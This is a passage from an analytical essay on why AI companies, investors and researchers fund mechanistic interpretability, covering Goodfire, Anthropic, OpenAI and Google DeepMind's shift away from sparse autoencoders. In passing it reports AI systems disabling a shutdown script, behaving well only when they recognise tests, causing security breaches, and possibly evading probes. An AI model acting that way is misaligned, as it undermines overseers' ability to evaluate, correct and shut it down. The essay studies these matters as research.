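In each of these cases, researchers turned a single finding into a design. Goodfire instead wants to use interpretability continuously during training. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls this "intentional design" and compares the move from ordinary training to intentional design with the move from selective breeding to genetic engineering.

In ordinary training, an algorithm calculates a change to the network's numbers after each batch of examples and applies all of it. If the examples are correct arithmetic written in the style of a pirate, the model gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. Intentional design tries to separate these lessons. A sparse autoencoder breaks the model's activity into features with readable labels, and Goodfire calculates how strongly the training signal pushes along each feature, taking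 account of how active the feature is. Someone can then choose to keep the improvement in arithmetic without the pirate style.

Deleting the pirate-accent part of the change doesn't work, because the model learns another way to represent the same thing. Goodfire says that better algorithms exist but doesn't describe them. It admits that other methods could solve the accent problem, such as training on paired answers with and without the accent. It claims that intentional design has the advantage of needing no extra data and working on each example separately.

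Goodfire's main reported result concerns hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. The company trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect hallucinations, then rewarded the model for answers that the probe classified as sound. A model trained this way may learn to evade the probe, so Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, whose internal activity training couldn't alter. Goodfire reports that the method worked through billions of tokens of training and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

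The essay gives no figure for how far hallucinations fell and cites no independent check of the result. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method, though it acknowledges that current techniques mostly shape fairly simple behaviours. Feature labels may also become inaccurate as training changes the model. Intentional design meets the inspiration condition almost by definition, but the evidence on improvement and adoption is limited so far.

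If intentional design does work on leading models, it will be a better example of spillover than H3, because it would need interpretability tools in every training run, while a company can copy a new architecture from a paper without doing any interpretability work. It might also make models easier to align, which is Goodfire's stated purpose. Goodfire acknowledges that a tool that has shaped a model in training is less trustworthy as an independent test of that model. It suggests using different tools for training and testing, and calls all such solutions hypothetical.

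### Do the gains last?

Sceptics accept that interpretability has inspired capabilities papers but argue that few of the ideas last. They often cite "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued that simple methods that use more computing power eventually beat clever ones that build in human understanding. A design can look good in a model with 125 million parameters and give no benefit in one a thousand times larger. On this view, only a few changes to neural network architecture have lasted, such as attention and the connections that let information skip layers, and H3 is not among them.

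Potts replies that ideas from interpretability needn't be specialised tricks. His example is how transformers represent word order. Researchers studied how the original scheme failed and replaced it with ones that scale better, which helped models process much longer texts. Goodfire makes a similar claim about intentional design, which it says puts more computation into training instead of hard-wiring human ideas into the model.

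Both replies are reasonable, but they are mostly about what interpretability could do. The sceptics' evidence is also incomplete. Most architectural ideas fail at scale, whatever their source, so most interpretability-inspired ones should be expected to fail too. Their failure would count against interpretability only if they failed more often than ideas from trial and error.

### Influence that leaves no citation

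Another reply is that interpretability has changed how engineers think. One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a 2023 forum post by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, argued that Chris Olah's articles are among the most used resources in machine learning courses, so people evidently think they help. The commenter added that anyone trying to build advanced AI as fast as possible would want to hire Olah.

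An opponent thought that courses use Olah's work because it is interesting and well presented, and noted that they also teach proofs that no working engineer needs. Another commenter said that Olah's blog contained mostly research on image models, which hadn't improved those models, and explanations of a type of network that transformers had since replaced. Someone replied that people now describe language models with ideas from that research, such as simple features that combine into more abstract ones. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that those ideas helped anyone build a better model.

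The two main disputants proposed a hypothetical test in which good engineers would name ten things to read to get better at their job. Olah's defender first predicted that a decent number of Olah's interpretability articles would make both the top ten and the top hundred by number of mentions. The sceptic offered an even bet that none would make the top ten, and put the true odds at about four to one. The defender then called the top ten a high bar and asked for odds of two to one.

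A reading list would show what engineers value, but not whether it affects what they build. Better evidence would be engineers' accounts of particular decisions that an idea from interpretability changed, backed by documents from the time. A company could also compare similar teams that had more or less contact with its interpretability researchers. Without such evidence, the claim is almost impossible to disprove. It also creates a problem for the spillover explanation, because an influence too diffuse for anyone to notice can't be the reason a manager pays for the work. People inside the company would have to be able to see the influence, even if outsiders couldn't.

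### The argument over publication

The same post is evidence of what researchers expected in 2023. Hobbhahn and Chan wrote it partly because of alarm over H3. They report that induction heads were a core motivation for two recent capabilities papers, apparently H3 and Hyena, and that the papers' authors had confirmed this. Beyond those two, Hobbhahn and Chan thought that research on the workings of particular networks had led to very few capability gains. They still recommended sharing the riskiest findings only with a small trusted group at first.

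Their reason was that they expected interpretability to become more useful for capabilities as it became more useful for safety. Several contributors agreed. Neel Nanda thought interpretability had had little effect on either so far, mostly because researchers weren't yet very good at it, and that success would probably help both. Lucius, who gave only his first name, thought alignment required enough understanding to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone who understood that much could probably build much stronger models. Nate Soares wanted a large community whose members would share findings with each other but not with outsiders.

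Others were less concerned that interpretability research would advance capabilities. Stephen Casper observed that methods for making networks more interpretable usually make them worse at their tasks, and that RLHF was already changing the world while people worried about interpretability. A commenter argued that publishing interpretability research was bound to help safety more than capabilities, because far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities.

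So well-informed people expected spillover before there was much evidence of it. But those who wrote about it saw it as a drawback of their work, and they had little evidence about whether their funders saw it as a benefit. One commenter suspected that Anthropic's interpretability team was under substantial pressure to produce findings that would help the rest of the company, while another thought that the team chose its research directions almost entirely by itself. Neither offered evidence from inside the company.

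### What a poor record can show

Companies fund research for what they expect it to produce, so a poor record weakens the spillover explanation without refuting it. As an invented example, suppose a company spends $5 billion a year on training models and $25 million on interpretability. If each year brings a 5% chance of a discovery that saves a tenth of one year's training bill, the expected saving is $25 million, which equals the interpretability budget. The company would still have a 77% chance of going five years without a success. So a company could sensibly fund interpretability for the chance of a rare, large gain and still see a long run of failures. Such a run is much harder to reconcile with the idea that companies fund interpretability because it regularly improves their models.

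The published cases also probably understate how much interpretability research has helped capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that interpretability tools could help capabilities researchers by showing them sooner whether a change to a model had worked. Such help would produce no new architecture and probably no paper, so the four-step test would miss it. Companies may also keep their most valuable findings to themselves.

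Anthropic has published a great deal of interpretability research that its competitors can read for free, including its work on induction heads. This would be a strange policy if its leaders thought that most of the work gave them a technical advantage. They may think so about the research they hold back, but outsiders don't know how much of it there is.

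## Do companies and investors pay for interpretability because they expect it to improve products?

Some of them clearly do. Investors have put $207 million into the interpretability company Goodfire, and they have talked mostly about products. The large AI companies are harder to judge because their leaders give both safety and commercial reasons.

### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

In their study of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each kind of safety research. They considered the company's reputation with customers and potential staff, its position under regulation, and whether the research would make its AI systems more useful.

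They expected mechanistic interpretability to do little for a company's reputation with customers, most of whom will never see the research. But technical people can recognise impressive work in the area, so it should help with hiring.

Regulation could make a company more or less willing to pay for interpretability. Several jurisdictions are considering rules that would require explanations for some AI decisions, and a company that understands its models better than its rivals do would find it easier to comply. For example, a government might forbid driverless cars from using pedestrians' demographic details when planning for a crash, and the manufacturer would then have to show what information its model uses. But such a rule depends on interpretability tools, so a company might fear that progress on them would bring burdensome rules sooner.

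Delaney and colleagues argue that people who understand models better will find it easier to design better ones, and they cite the paper on Hyena. They say the benefit could be large but is indirect, since nobody knows which capabilities it would unlock. RLHF, by comparison, made chatbots much more helpful almost immediately. They also expect corporate decision-makers to be less attracted to techniques that still need years of research, which would make interpretability harder to argue for inside a company than RLHF.

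This is reasoning about what a company ought to want, and Delaney and colleagues didn't measure what any company did want. The reasoning is also hard to check against their paper counts. They think research on making AI systems honest would be extremely valuable to companies, yet they found only three papers on it, and they note that companies might not publish research that makes their products more useful. If so, a high or a low count could be a sign of commercial interest.

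Delaney and colleagues left the companies' own values out of their analysis, partly because a general wish to reduce risk doesn't determine which research a company prefers. For interpretability, this may be a serious omission. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers (the study gives the total as 17 in one place and 19 in another), and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this focus may reflect the company's values and history. That explanation seems right to me only if the other two companies weren't hiding much more of their work. All three compete for similar staff, face similar regulators and would gain from understanding their models, so shared incentives don't explain why one of them wrote about two-thirds of the papers.

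### What Anthropic's chief executive has said

Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* is the fullest public statement of motive. He starts with safety, arguing that engineers who can't see inside a model struggle to rule out that it will deceive people or seek power, and that they can find jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its restrictions) only by trial and error.

Amodei then gives commercial reasons. Businesses avoid AI in high-stakes financial work and other risky settings because nobody can fully set limits on its mistakes. In mortgage lending, the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, which rules out a model that nobody can explain. Later in the essay, he says Anthropic will try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explanations.

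Amodei makes this claim while urging Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on interpretability, so it may not be the admission that plex's argument needs. He writes that competitors who don't want Anthropic to have this advantage should invest more themselves. An executive who cared only about safety would have a good reason to write this, since rivals may respond better to a commercial threat than to a moral appeal, while one who cared only about profit would have less reason to, because it invites competition.

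The advantage Amodei describes also differs from the one that worries plex. A lender that can explain a model's decisions can use the model where the law previously prohibited it, but the model is no more capable than before. Anthropic could still spend the extra revenue on training stronger models, so plex might not be very reassured, but that is a much less direct route to stronger AI than finding and fixing an inefficiency inside a network.

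Amodei also uses the essay to advertise vacancies on Anthropic's interpretability team and to ask governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. He opposes making the tests compulsory for now because, he argues, nobody yet knows what a law should require. This proposal suits Anthropic's interests, since a company with a strong interpretability team would look good under a disclosure rule and would avoid a rigid testing rule. But someone with no commercial interest could sensibly propose the same thing.

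Public statements like these are better evidence of which reasons an executive expects an audience to accept than of how the company sets its budget. The motives for Anthropic's wider safety work are similarly ambiguous. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the company's system cards, the long reports on risk published with new models, take effort that could have gone toward commercial advantage. Fortune (2026), covering his essay, reported that Anthropic had found its focus on safety helped it win business from large companies. Both could be true, since a report can cost money while the reputation it supports brings in customers. But if safety work attracts customers, outsiders can infer little about why the company started a safety project from its commercial success.

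A company's internal targets would be better evidence of why it funds interpretability. The only target Amodei has made public is for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. That target is about diagnosing models, not training them faster, but a company that cared only about its products would also want to find most of those problems.

Amodei also recounts that Olah worked on mechanistic interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI, and that when the two of them and others founded Anthropic, they made it a central part of the company's direction. The interest therefore predates the company, which fits an explanation based on the founders better than one in which managers compared the options and chose the most profitable. The founders may also have expected it to be profitable.

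### What Goodfire's investors bought

Goodfire's funding is more openly commercial. The company has announced three rounds:

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed | Tools for debugging and editing models |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Ember, a platform for examining and changing a model's internal features |
| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | A "model design environment" for building and monitoring models and for scientific discovery |

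Goodfire first pitched interpretability as a way to save developers trouble. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, cites a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders had experienced at least one bad consequence of unintended model behaviour. She writes that interpretability could reduce the need for expensive retraining and trial-and-error prompting. Deng also describes Goodfire as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, that hopes to reduce catastrophic risks.

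Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* gives two investors' reasons for investing. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures cited helping businesses understand, guide and control their AI systems. Amodei, whose company also invested, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable, and presented this as a foundation for developing powerful AI responsibly.

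Anthropic contributed only $1 million, or 2%, of that round, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 that takes the figure from the technology publication The Information. It was also Anthropic's first direct investment in another startup. A company that expected Goodfire to be very profitable would presumably have wanted a larger stake, though $1 million might be a reasonable price for good relations with a possible supplier. The investment is too small to establish Anthropic's motives, let alone show that it was betting on a commercial return.

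The third round valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes two uses for the company's platform, intentional design and scientific discovery. Goodfire reports that it halved a language model's hallucinations through intentional design. In scientific discovery, researchers examine a model trained on scientific data to find out what it has learned that people don't yet know.

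Scientific work is a substantial part of Goodfire's business. Goodfire examined a model built by Prima Mente and reports finding a new class of biomarkers (measurable biological signs) for detecting Alzheimer's disease. It also studies models that process DNA with the Mayo Clinic, and in July 2025 it announced a partnership in materials science.

People who pay for this research clearly expect something useful from it. But finding a biomarker for Alzheimer's doesn't make language models more capable or safer, so the $207 million overstates what investors have spent on alignment research. The staff counts may also be too high, because the 2025 list of AI safety organisations puts all 29 of Goodfire's full-time-equivalent staff under interpretability, including any who work on genomics.

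### Is training central to Goodfire's business?

Goodfire's work on training is the part of its business that matters for the spillover explanation. After Goodfire published its essay on intentional design in February 2026, a critic on LessWrong argued that training models with interpretability was crucial to the company's income, citing its marketing and conversations with people who had worked with it. Another commenter replied that none of the work they had seen Goodfire do for a real customer involved such training, and that they thought it was one of several directions and not crucial to profits. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, confirmed that this reply was correct.

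The funding announcement gives each side some support. It calls intentional design "the first pillar" of Goodfire's work, but it uses the term to cover debugging and monitoring as well as training. Goodfire says it is only beginning to put more energy into training.

McGrath also thought it highly unlikely that the leading AI companies would be among Goodfire's main customers. Each would want exclusive use of a training method, so the contract would have to be enormous to be worthwhile. A customer paying that much would have a strong incentive to develop the method itself, and Goodfire could hardly help install it without revealing how it worked.

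McGrath still did not rule out such customers. He wrote that Goodfire might want to sell them tools for monitoring a finished model, or a training method that had passed demanding safety tests. A safe method would be useless unless somebody used it on the models that mattered, and he admitted that he had not yet worked out how that would happen.

The critic welcomed this answer but was still puzzled about how the investors expected to profit, since most of the money seemed to be in training the strongest models. The critic expected that if a leading company started using Goodfire's methods, it would eventually buy Goodfire, which would remove McGrath's difficulties over contracts and secrecy.

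### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken to Goodfire several times that summer about buying the company. The price under discussion was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. As IT之家 relays the story, which cites unnamed people, the two companies failed to agree because Goodfire's management thought the company would be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

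The two companies agreed on a partnership instead. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, with access to signals from the training process, and look for unintended behaviour that ordinary monitoring might miss. They will report mainly to OpenAI's own research teams, although Goodfire plans to publish some of the results.

This makes McGrath's forecast about customers look too cautious and the critic's look fairly good, but it gives less support to plex. According to The Information, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Such breaches are a safety problem and also a commercial one, because customers have reason to avoid a system whose maker can't explain why it broke into something. Neither report describes OpenAI as looking for inefficiencies to fix, though researchers who watch a model train might well find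 some.

Excitement about the science may also have played a part. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. In October 2026 Cammarata published an essay arguing that neural networks are much easier to read than most researchers believe. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, using modern AI tools, he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that such readings would give a complete picture, since a neuron with a harmless meaning could still be part of a harmful plan when combined with others.

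Some OpenAI staff called the essay historic. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes a social media commenter who observed that the most enthusiastic people were OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while specialists thought the essay was merely fine. This impression comes from a few days of posts. But if the people who control budgets are more hopeful than the specialists, they could fund interpretability because of expectations that the researchers don't share.

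### Benefits that are large but diffuse

Companies might also pay for interpretability because it improves their engineers' general understanding. A commenter on plex's post compared interpretability's influence to that of *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a textbook that many of the best people in machine learning love. Nobody can name a model that exists because of the book, but the commenter was confident that it had helped.

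The commenter who proposed the tractability explanation replied that organisations usually underfund work whose benefits are large but diffuse, and that people often do it because they care about it. If so, the more strongly incentives shape a company, the more we would expect it to neglect such work.

A third participant thought this confused following incentives with being short-sighted. Startups spend heavily on culture, hiring and training, which sets them back for the first three to twelve months but benefits them over one to five years. Amazon and Facebook respond to incentives as much as any company, yet their leaders often support projects that look like wasted effort for years. The first commenter agreed that very successful companies have leaders with unusual vision, but thought this vision usually covers only one or a few parts of the business and local incentives shape the rest.

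The reply about long-term investment explains why a company might accept a delay, but the objection was that nobody can trace or keep the benefits. A company that improves its hiring keeps the eventual benefit, but one that publishes an interpretability finding may wait just as long and then share the benefit with every competitor that reads the paper. A patient leader has a commercial reason to fund this work only if the company gains more from it than its rivals do, perhaps because the researchers sit near the training teams and can answer their questions. OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire seems designed to secure this kind of advantage. When a company publishes its research, it can probably keep the gain in reputation more easily than the gain in understanding.

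### How much of the funding commercial value explains

Another commenter on plex's post agreed that commercial incentives shape a lot of safety work, sometimes without the researchers noticing, because a useful project attracts more support from the organisation. But the commenter was quite sceptical that mechanistic interpretability gets much more money because it is a good commercial bet. They guessed that direct commercial value accounts for less than half of the funding for company safety teams focused on the most extreme risks.

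The commenter based this guess on personal experience and on what the teams tend to work on, and chose not to argue for it at length. The guess is also compatible with indirect motives. The commenter found it plausible that Anthropic's interpretability team hires some junior staff partly because those hires might later move to capabilities work.

One participant tried to work out how interpretability could earn money directly. A company might use it to find the training data that most improves a model's test scores, but the participant thought the methods were still expensive to run on large models and that researchers could already guess which data would help. Goodfire seems more optimistic, since in June 2026 it published research on predicting and shaping, before training begins, what a model will learn from its data.

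The timing also makes it less likely that investors made the area popular. Delaney and colleagues counted papers that had appeared by the end of July 2024, and about a quarter of them were on mechanistic interpretability. Goodfire announced its first $7 million on 15 August. When plex complained in October that interpretability was taking over the field, Goodfire had raised only 3% of its current total.

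If anything, the area's popularity helped attract the investors. McGrath founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team before he helped start Goodfire, and Goodfire promotes its researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind in its funding announcements. Venture capitalists could back a team of experts because other organisations had already spent years paying people to develop that expertise. Venture capital may still explain some of the area's growth since 2024, particularly if it draws researchers out of universities and nonprofits.

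The timing doesn't rule out commercial motives at the AI companies, which were paying for this research long before venture capitalists began funding it. Google and OpenAI each employed Olah before Anthropic did. It is much harder to find out what their managers hoped to get from his work. An essay that Amodei wrote in 2025, with a product to sell and competitors to persuade, is a poor guide to their motives.

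## Do tractable problems and quick feedback explain the interest?

Managers could hire only people who wanted to work on interpretability, whatever the managers themselves hoped to get from it. The tractability explanation is mainly about those people. A problem can be tractable because a first result comes quickly, because experiments need few resources, because it's easy to tell whether they worked, or because the work is likely to be published. A research area can do well on one of these and badly on another, and interpretability doesn't clearly lead on all four.

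### Time, cost, clarity and publication

Interpretability seems to give quick first results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind team says it aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working. Newcomers seem to expect quick results too. According to *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, a 2023 critique, Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its hackathons on other topics. At ARENA, an AI safety training programme, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were on interpretability, though that may partly reflect what the course had taught.

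Scalable oversight can also give fairly quick feedback. In debate, one of its methods, AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, and a newcomer could plausibly build a small demonstration in a few months. Agent foundations seems to be the slowest of the three, since a theorist may spend the same amount of time learning only that an idea fails.

The areas differ less clearly in cost. Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in 2025 that interpretability is easy to get into without much computing power. That is true of experiments on small public models, but sparse autoencoders are expensive to train, so outsiders often rely on ones that companies have released. Experiments on scalable oversight may need paid human judges, or models good enough to argue well. Agent foundations is theoretical and needs hardly any computing power, so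 it would be the crowded area if low cost were the main attraction.

Researchers in all three areas can get clear answers to questions close to the ones that matter. An interpretability researcher can measure how well a probe sorts harmful prompts from harmless ones. A debate researcher can count how often the judge picks an answer the experimenter knows is right, and a theorist can check a proof. But the probe may miss a deceptive model, debate may fail when nobody knows the right answer, and the theorem may not describe any real AI system.

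Interpretability has about four times as many conference papers as scalable oversight and 24 times as many as agent foundations, but it is hard to estimate the chance of publishing from these counts because they leave out everyone who tried and failed. Dividing the counts by Arb Research's staff estimates gives between 0.7 and 1.7 papers per full-time researcher in interpretability and between 0.4 and 1.9 in theory. This is very crude, because it compares eight years of papers with one year's staff, and many of the papers came from people outside the safety community. Still, the ranges overlap so much that interpretability may have more papers only because it has more researchers.

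### How easy problems could take over a field

The selection argument comes from *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He assumes that most of the field works on easier problems rather than the ones that matter most, and tries to explain how that happened.

He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, with similar backgrounds, who have just finished a training programme or received a small grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when its overseers can't check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate. After the same few months he has some toy results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him.

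No one here has to be foolish or greedy. Alice is right to stop, and if she had continued without results, a funder would have had a decent reason to support someone else. Wentworth thinks the problem is that funders can easily see whether Bob has produced something but can hardly measure whether it helps humanity survive. If this happens to enough people, most of those left in the field will be working on easy problems.

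Differences in retention can have a large effect. Suppose two areas start with 100 researchers each, and one keeps 80% of its people each year while the other keeps 50%. After three years, the first has about 51 people (100 × 0.8³) and the second has 12 or 13 (100 × 0.5³). The even split has become roughly four to one, though nobody was paid to prefer either area.

New recruits limit the effect. An area stops growing when its yearly losses equal its yearly intake, so if 20 people a year join each area and the retention rates stay the same, the areas eventually settle at 100 and 40 researchers, a ratio of only 2.5 to one. By Arb Research's estimates, interpretability is more than five times the size of theory. With equal recruitment, theory would have to lose people at more than five times the rate of interpretability to produce that ratio in the long run, for example more than 50% a year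 against 10%. That is possible, but I would guess that unequal recruitment explains much of the difference.

The ARENA projects support the same conclusion. Their participants chose interpretability before any funder had much chance to drop them, so selection among working researchers can't explain their choice. Wentworth proposes another mechanism for newcomers, which he calls "flinching away".

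Wentworth's example is Carol, who also starts on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that if an AI system can tamper with its sensors, her feedback about whether a method works may be false. She briefly wonders how to solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and within seconds turns back to something easier. Afterwards, she may justify this by saying that the easier version is useful progress, or that near-term AI will help solve the rest. But Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't ask whether her work bears on the hard problem, because her friends treat it as useful and that is enough encouragement.

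Readers disagreed about whether people do this. One objected that researchers win respect for pointing out new difficulties, which should reward Carol for staying with hers. Another recalled people saying openly, some years earlier, that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends. A third had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over about two years and thought the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable things. The sceptic thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the big problem. These readers move in different circles and disagree about which work is useful, so their estimates are weak evidence of how often people flinch.

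Wentworth extends the selection story to companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI also needs a safety strategy, and hears from two safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other's view, interpreted loosely, can be made to fit with racing, so the executive adopts it. Interpretability could benefit from this kind of choice even if the executive doesn't expect it to improve capabilities, because a company can study its models without slowing down.

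### Is the feedback as good as it looks?

Interpretability researchers often learn quickly that they have found something, and much later what it was.

In an 80,000 Hours interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda gave an example from research on editing a model's knowledge. Researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When they asked how to get there, the model gave train directions to Rome, so they seemed to have changed a fact that the model could reason from. But later work showed that the edit could make the model say "Rome" too readily. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model might answer Rome. The edit had apparently left the old fact in place and added a stronger one that overrode it.

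Both explanations predict the train directions, so that test couldn't distinguish them. The difference matters for safety because a company that thinks it has deleted a model's knowledge of bioweapons may only have suppressed it. Nanda says someone with full control of a model can undo such suppression fairly easily.

Detailed explanations are hard to complete even for small models. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* discusses a well-known study of how GPT-2 small chooses between the names Mary and John when finishing a sentence. By the critique's estimate, explaining the full mechanism and the method would take a three-hour video, and the study still doesn't explain why those two names were the candidates. In another project, researchers tried to explain induction heads in a two-layer model. After four revisions, their explanation recovered 86% of the model's performance.

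The commenter who proposed the tractability explanation under *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* was also wary of early results, and warned against treating the paper that introduces a technique as the main evidence that the technique is good. Sparse autoencoders are an example of why this caution is needed.

### The sparse autoencoder results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in an early progress update that its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team spent much of 2024 on this. It could quickly measure success by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's internal activity from a small number of features, and new designs kept improving the score.

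But nobody knew how to interpret the score. A perfect reconstruction would have been ideal but was unrealistic, and the team could not tell how much error was acceptable. Looking back, the team says it learned little in its first six months about whether sparse autoencoders could make a model's activity readable.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and other members of the team reported a more demanding test. They tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, a public Google model. They compared an ordinary linear probe, which can use all the activity at one layer, with probes that use only a few sparse autoencoder features. The team expected the sparse probes to cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

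Smith and colleagues used 4,046 prompts to train the probes and 1,014 to validate them. A further 3,850 came from other datasets and included jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous instruction into capital letters. Smith and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and validation and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't properly fit even the training prompts. A probe using about 20 features fit them and did well on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

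The autoencoders also seemed to lose relevant information. On unfamiliar prompts, a linear probe trained on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity scored 0.048 worse than one trained on the original activity. The gap on the training prompts was less than 0.001, so a check on familiar data would have missed most of the problem.

Smith and colleagues point out that the comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. The team had learned from one feature that only the harmless prompts in the original data contained questions, so a probe could have identified them by their question marks alone. They removed this and similar clues, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. They also doubted that one task could be conclusive, and say they would not have changed direction without similar disappointments elsewhere. They stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders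 and speculated that the field had put too much into them.

One of those disappointments came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested probes across many datasets. Even where sparse autoencoders looked promising, simple methods gave similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say good results for sparse autoencoders "initially tricked" them, but the advantage disappeared when they tried harder to find a strong alternative. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, and the quicker assessment in their earlier post had been more favourable.

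The published record may have made early results look more promising than they were. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that there had been few negative results on practical tasks, and that the promising studies each examined a single example and varied in how rigorously they compared it with other methods. Researchers may not have looked for failures, or may have found them and written up something else.

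Later evidence has not restored the original hope. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activity in ways that matter, but it lets researchers check the autoencoders' output against the true features, which nobody can do for a real language model.

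Sparse autoencoders have done better when researchers don't know in advance what to look for. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Nanda says a team with sparse autoencoders won so easily that its one member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. The Google DeepMind team admires the experiment but notes that the teams could search the training documents that revealed the goal, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated document search.

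These results cast more doubt on whether interpretability has good feedback than on whether people like it for its feedback. A rising reconstruction score can keep someone motivated for a year even if it measures the wrong thing. The results also suggest that tractability does not fully explain the interest. Nanda calls the area an "enormous nerd snipe", a puzzle that clever people find hard to leave alone, and says that he and several colleagues are good at marketing it. People can be fascinated by a problem without making progress on it, and someone who cared only about reliable feedback might have tried the linear probe first.

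### What Google DeepMind changed

In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then chooses a proxy task, a measurable test on current models that stands in for that problem. It tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only when those fail.

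The team's main example is an Anthropic audit of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity linked to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They found the pattern using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The audit had a clear question, a simple method and a numerical result, though the team acknowledges that subtracting the pattern could itself cause bad behaviour in such tests.

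In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its task took priority over allowing the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and the team ended the project without examining the model's internals.

The team says it changed direction mainly because it was disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, including its own, and because newer models behave in ways that make safety problems easier to study directly. It denies that it needed to prove itself useful to Google and says it has a lot of autonomy. A team under commercial pressure might say the same, but neither the audit nor the shutdown study is obvious product work.

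Some critics thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. One commenter argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how his theory would change the world, let alone within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but believes too many already do so because they enjoy it.

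A later critic worried about combining the two goals. Interpretability researchers accept the extra work of studying a model's internals because they want to understand it. If they must also beat simpler methods on a proxy task, projects that only improve understanding will not survive. The team would presumably answer that a proxy task can test understanding, since researchers can predict the effect of changing part of a model and check whether they are right.

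This partly conflicts with Wentworth's account. Proxy tasks protect researchers from believing in methods that don't work, and the sparse autoencoder results suggest they need that protection. But a rule that a project must show promise in two weeks and eventually succeed at a measurable task could also drive out people like Alice faster than funders do. The team says researchers can try a different approach to the same hard problem every two weeks, which reduces the danger if they do return to that problem.

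### Did people leave, change methods or change the label?

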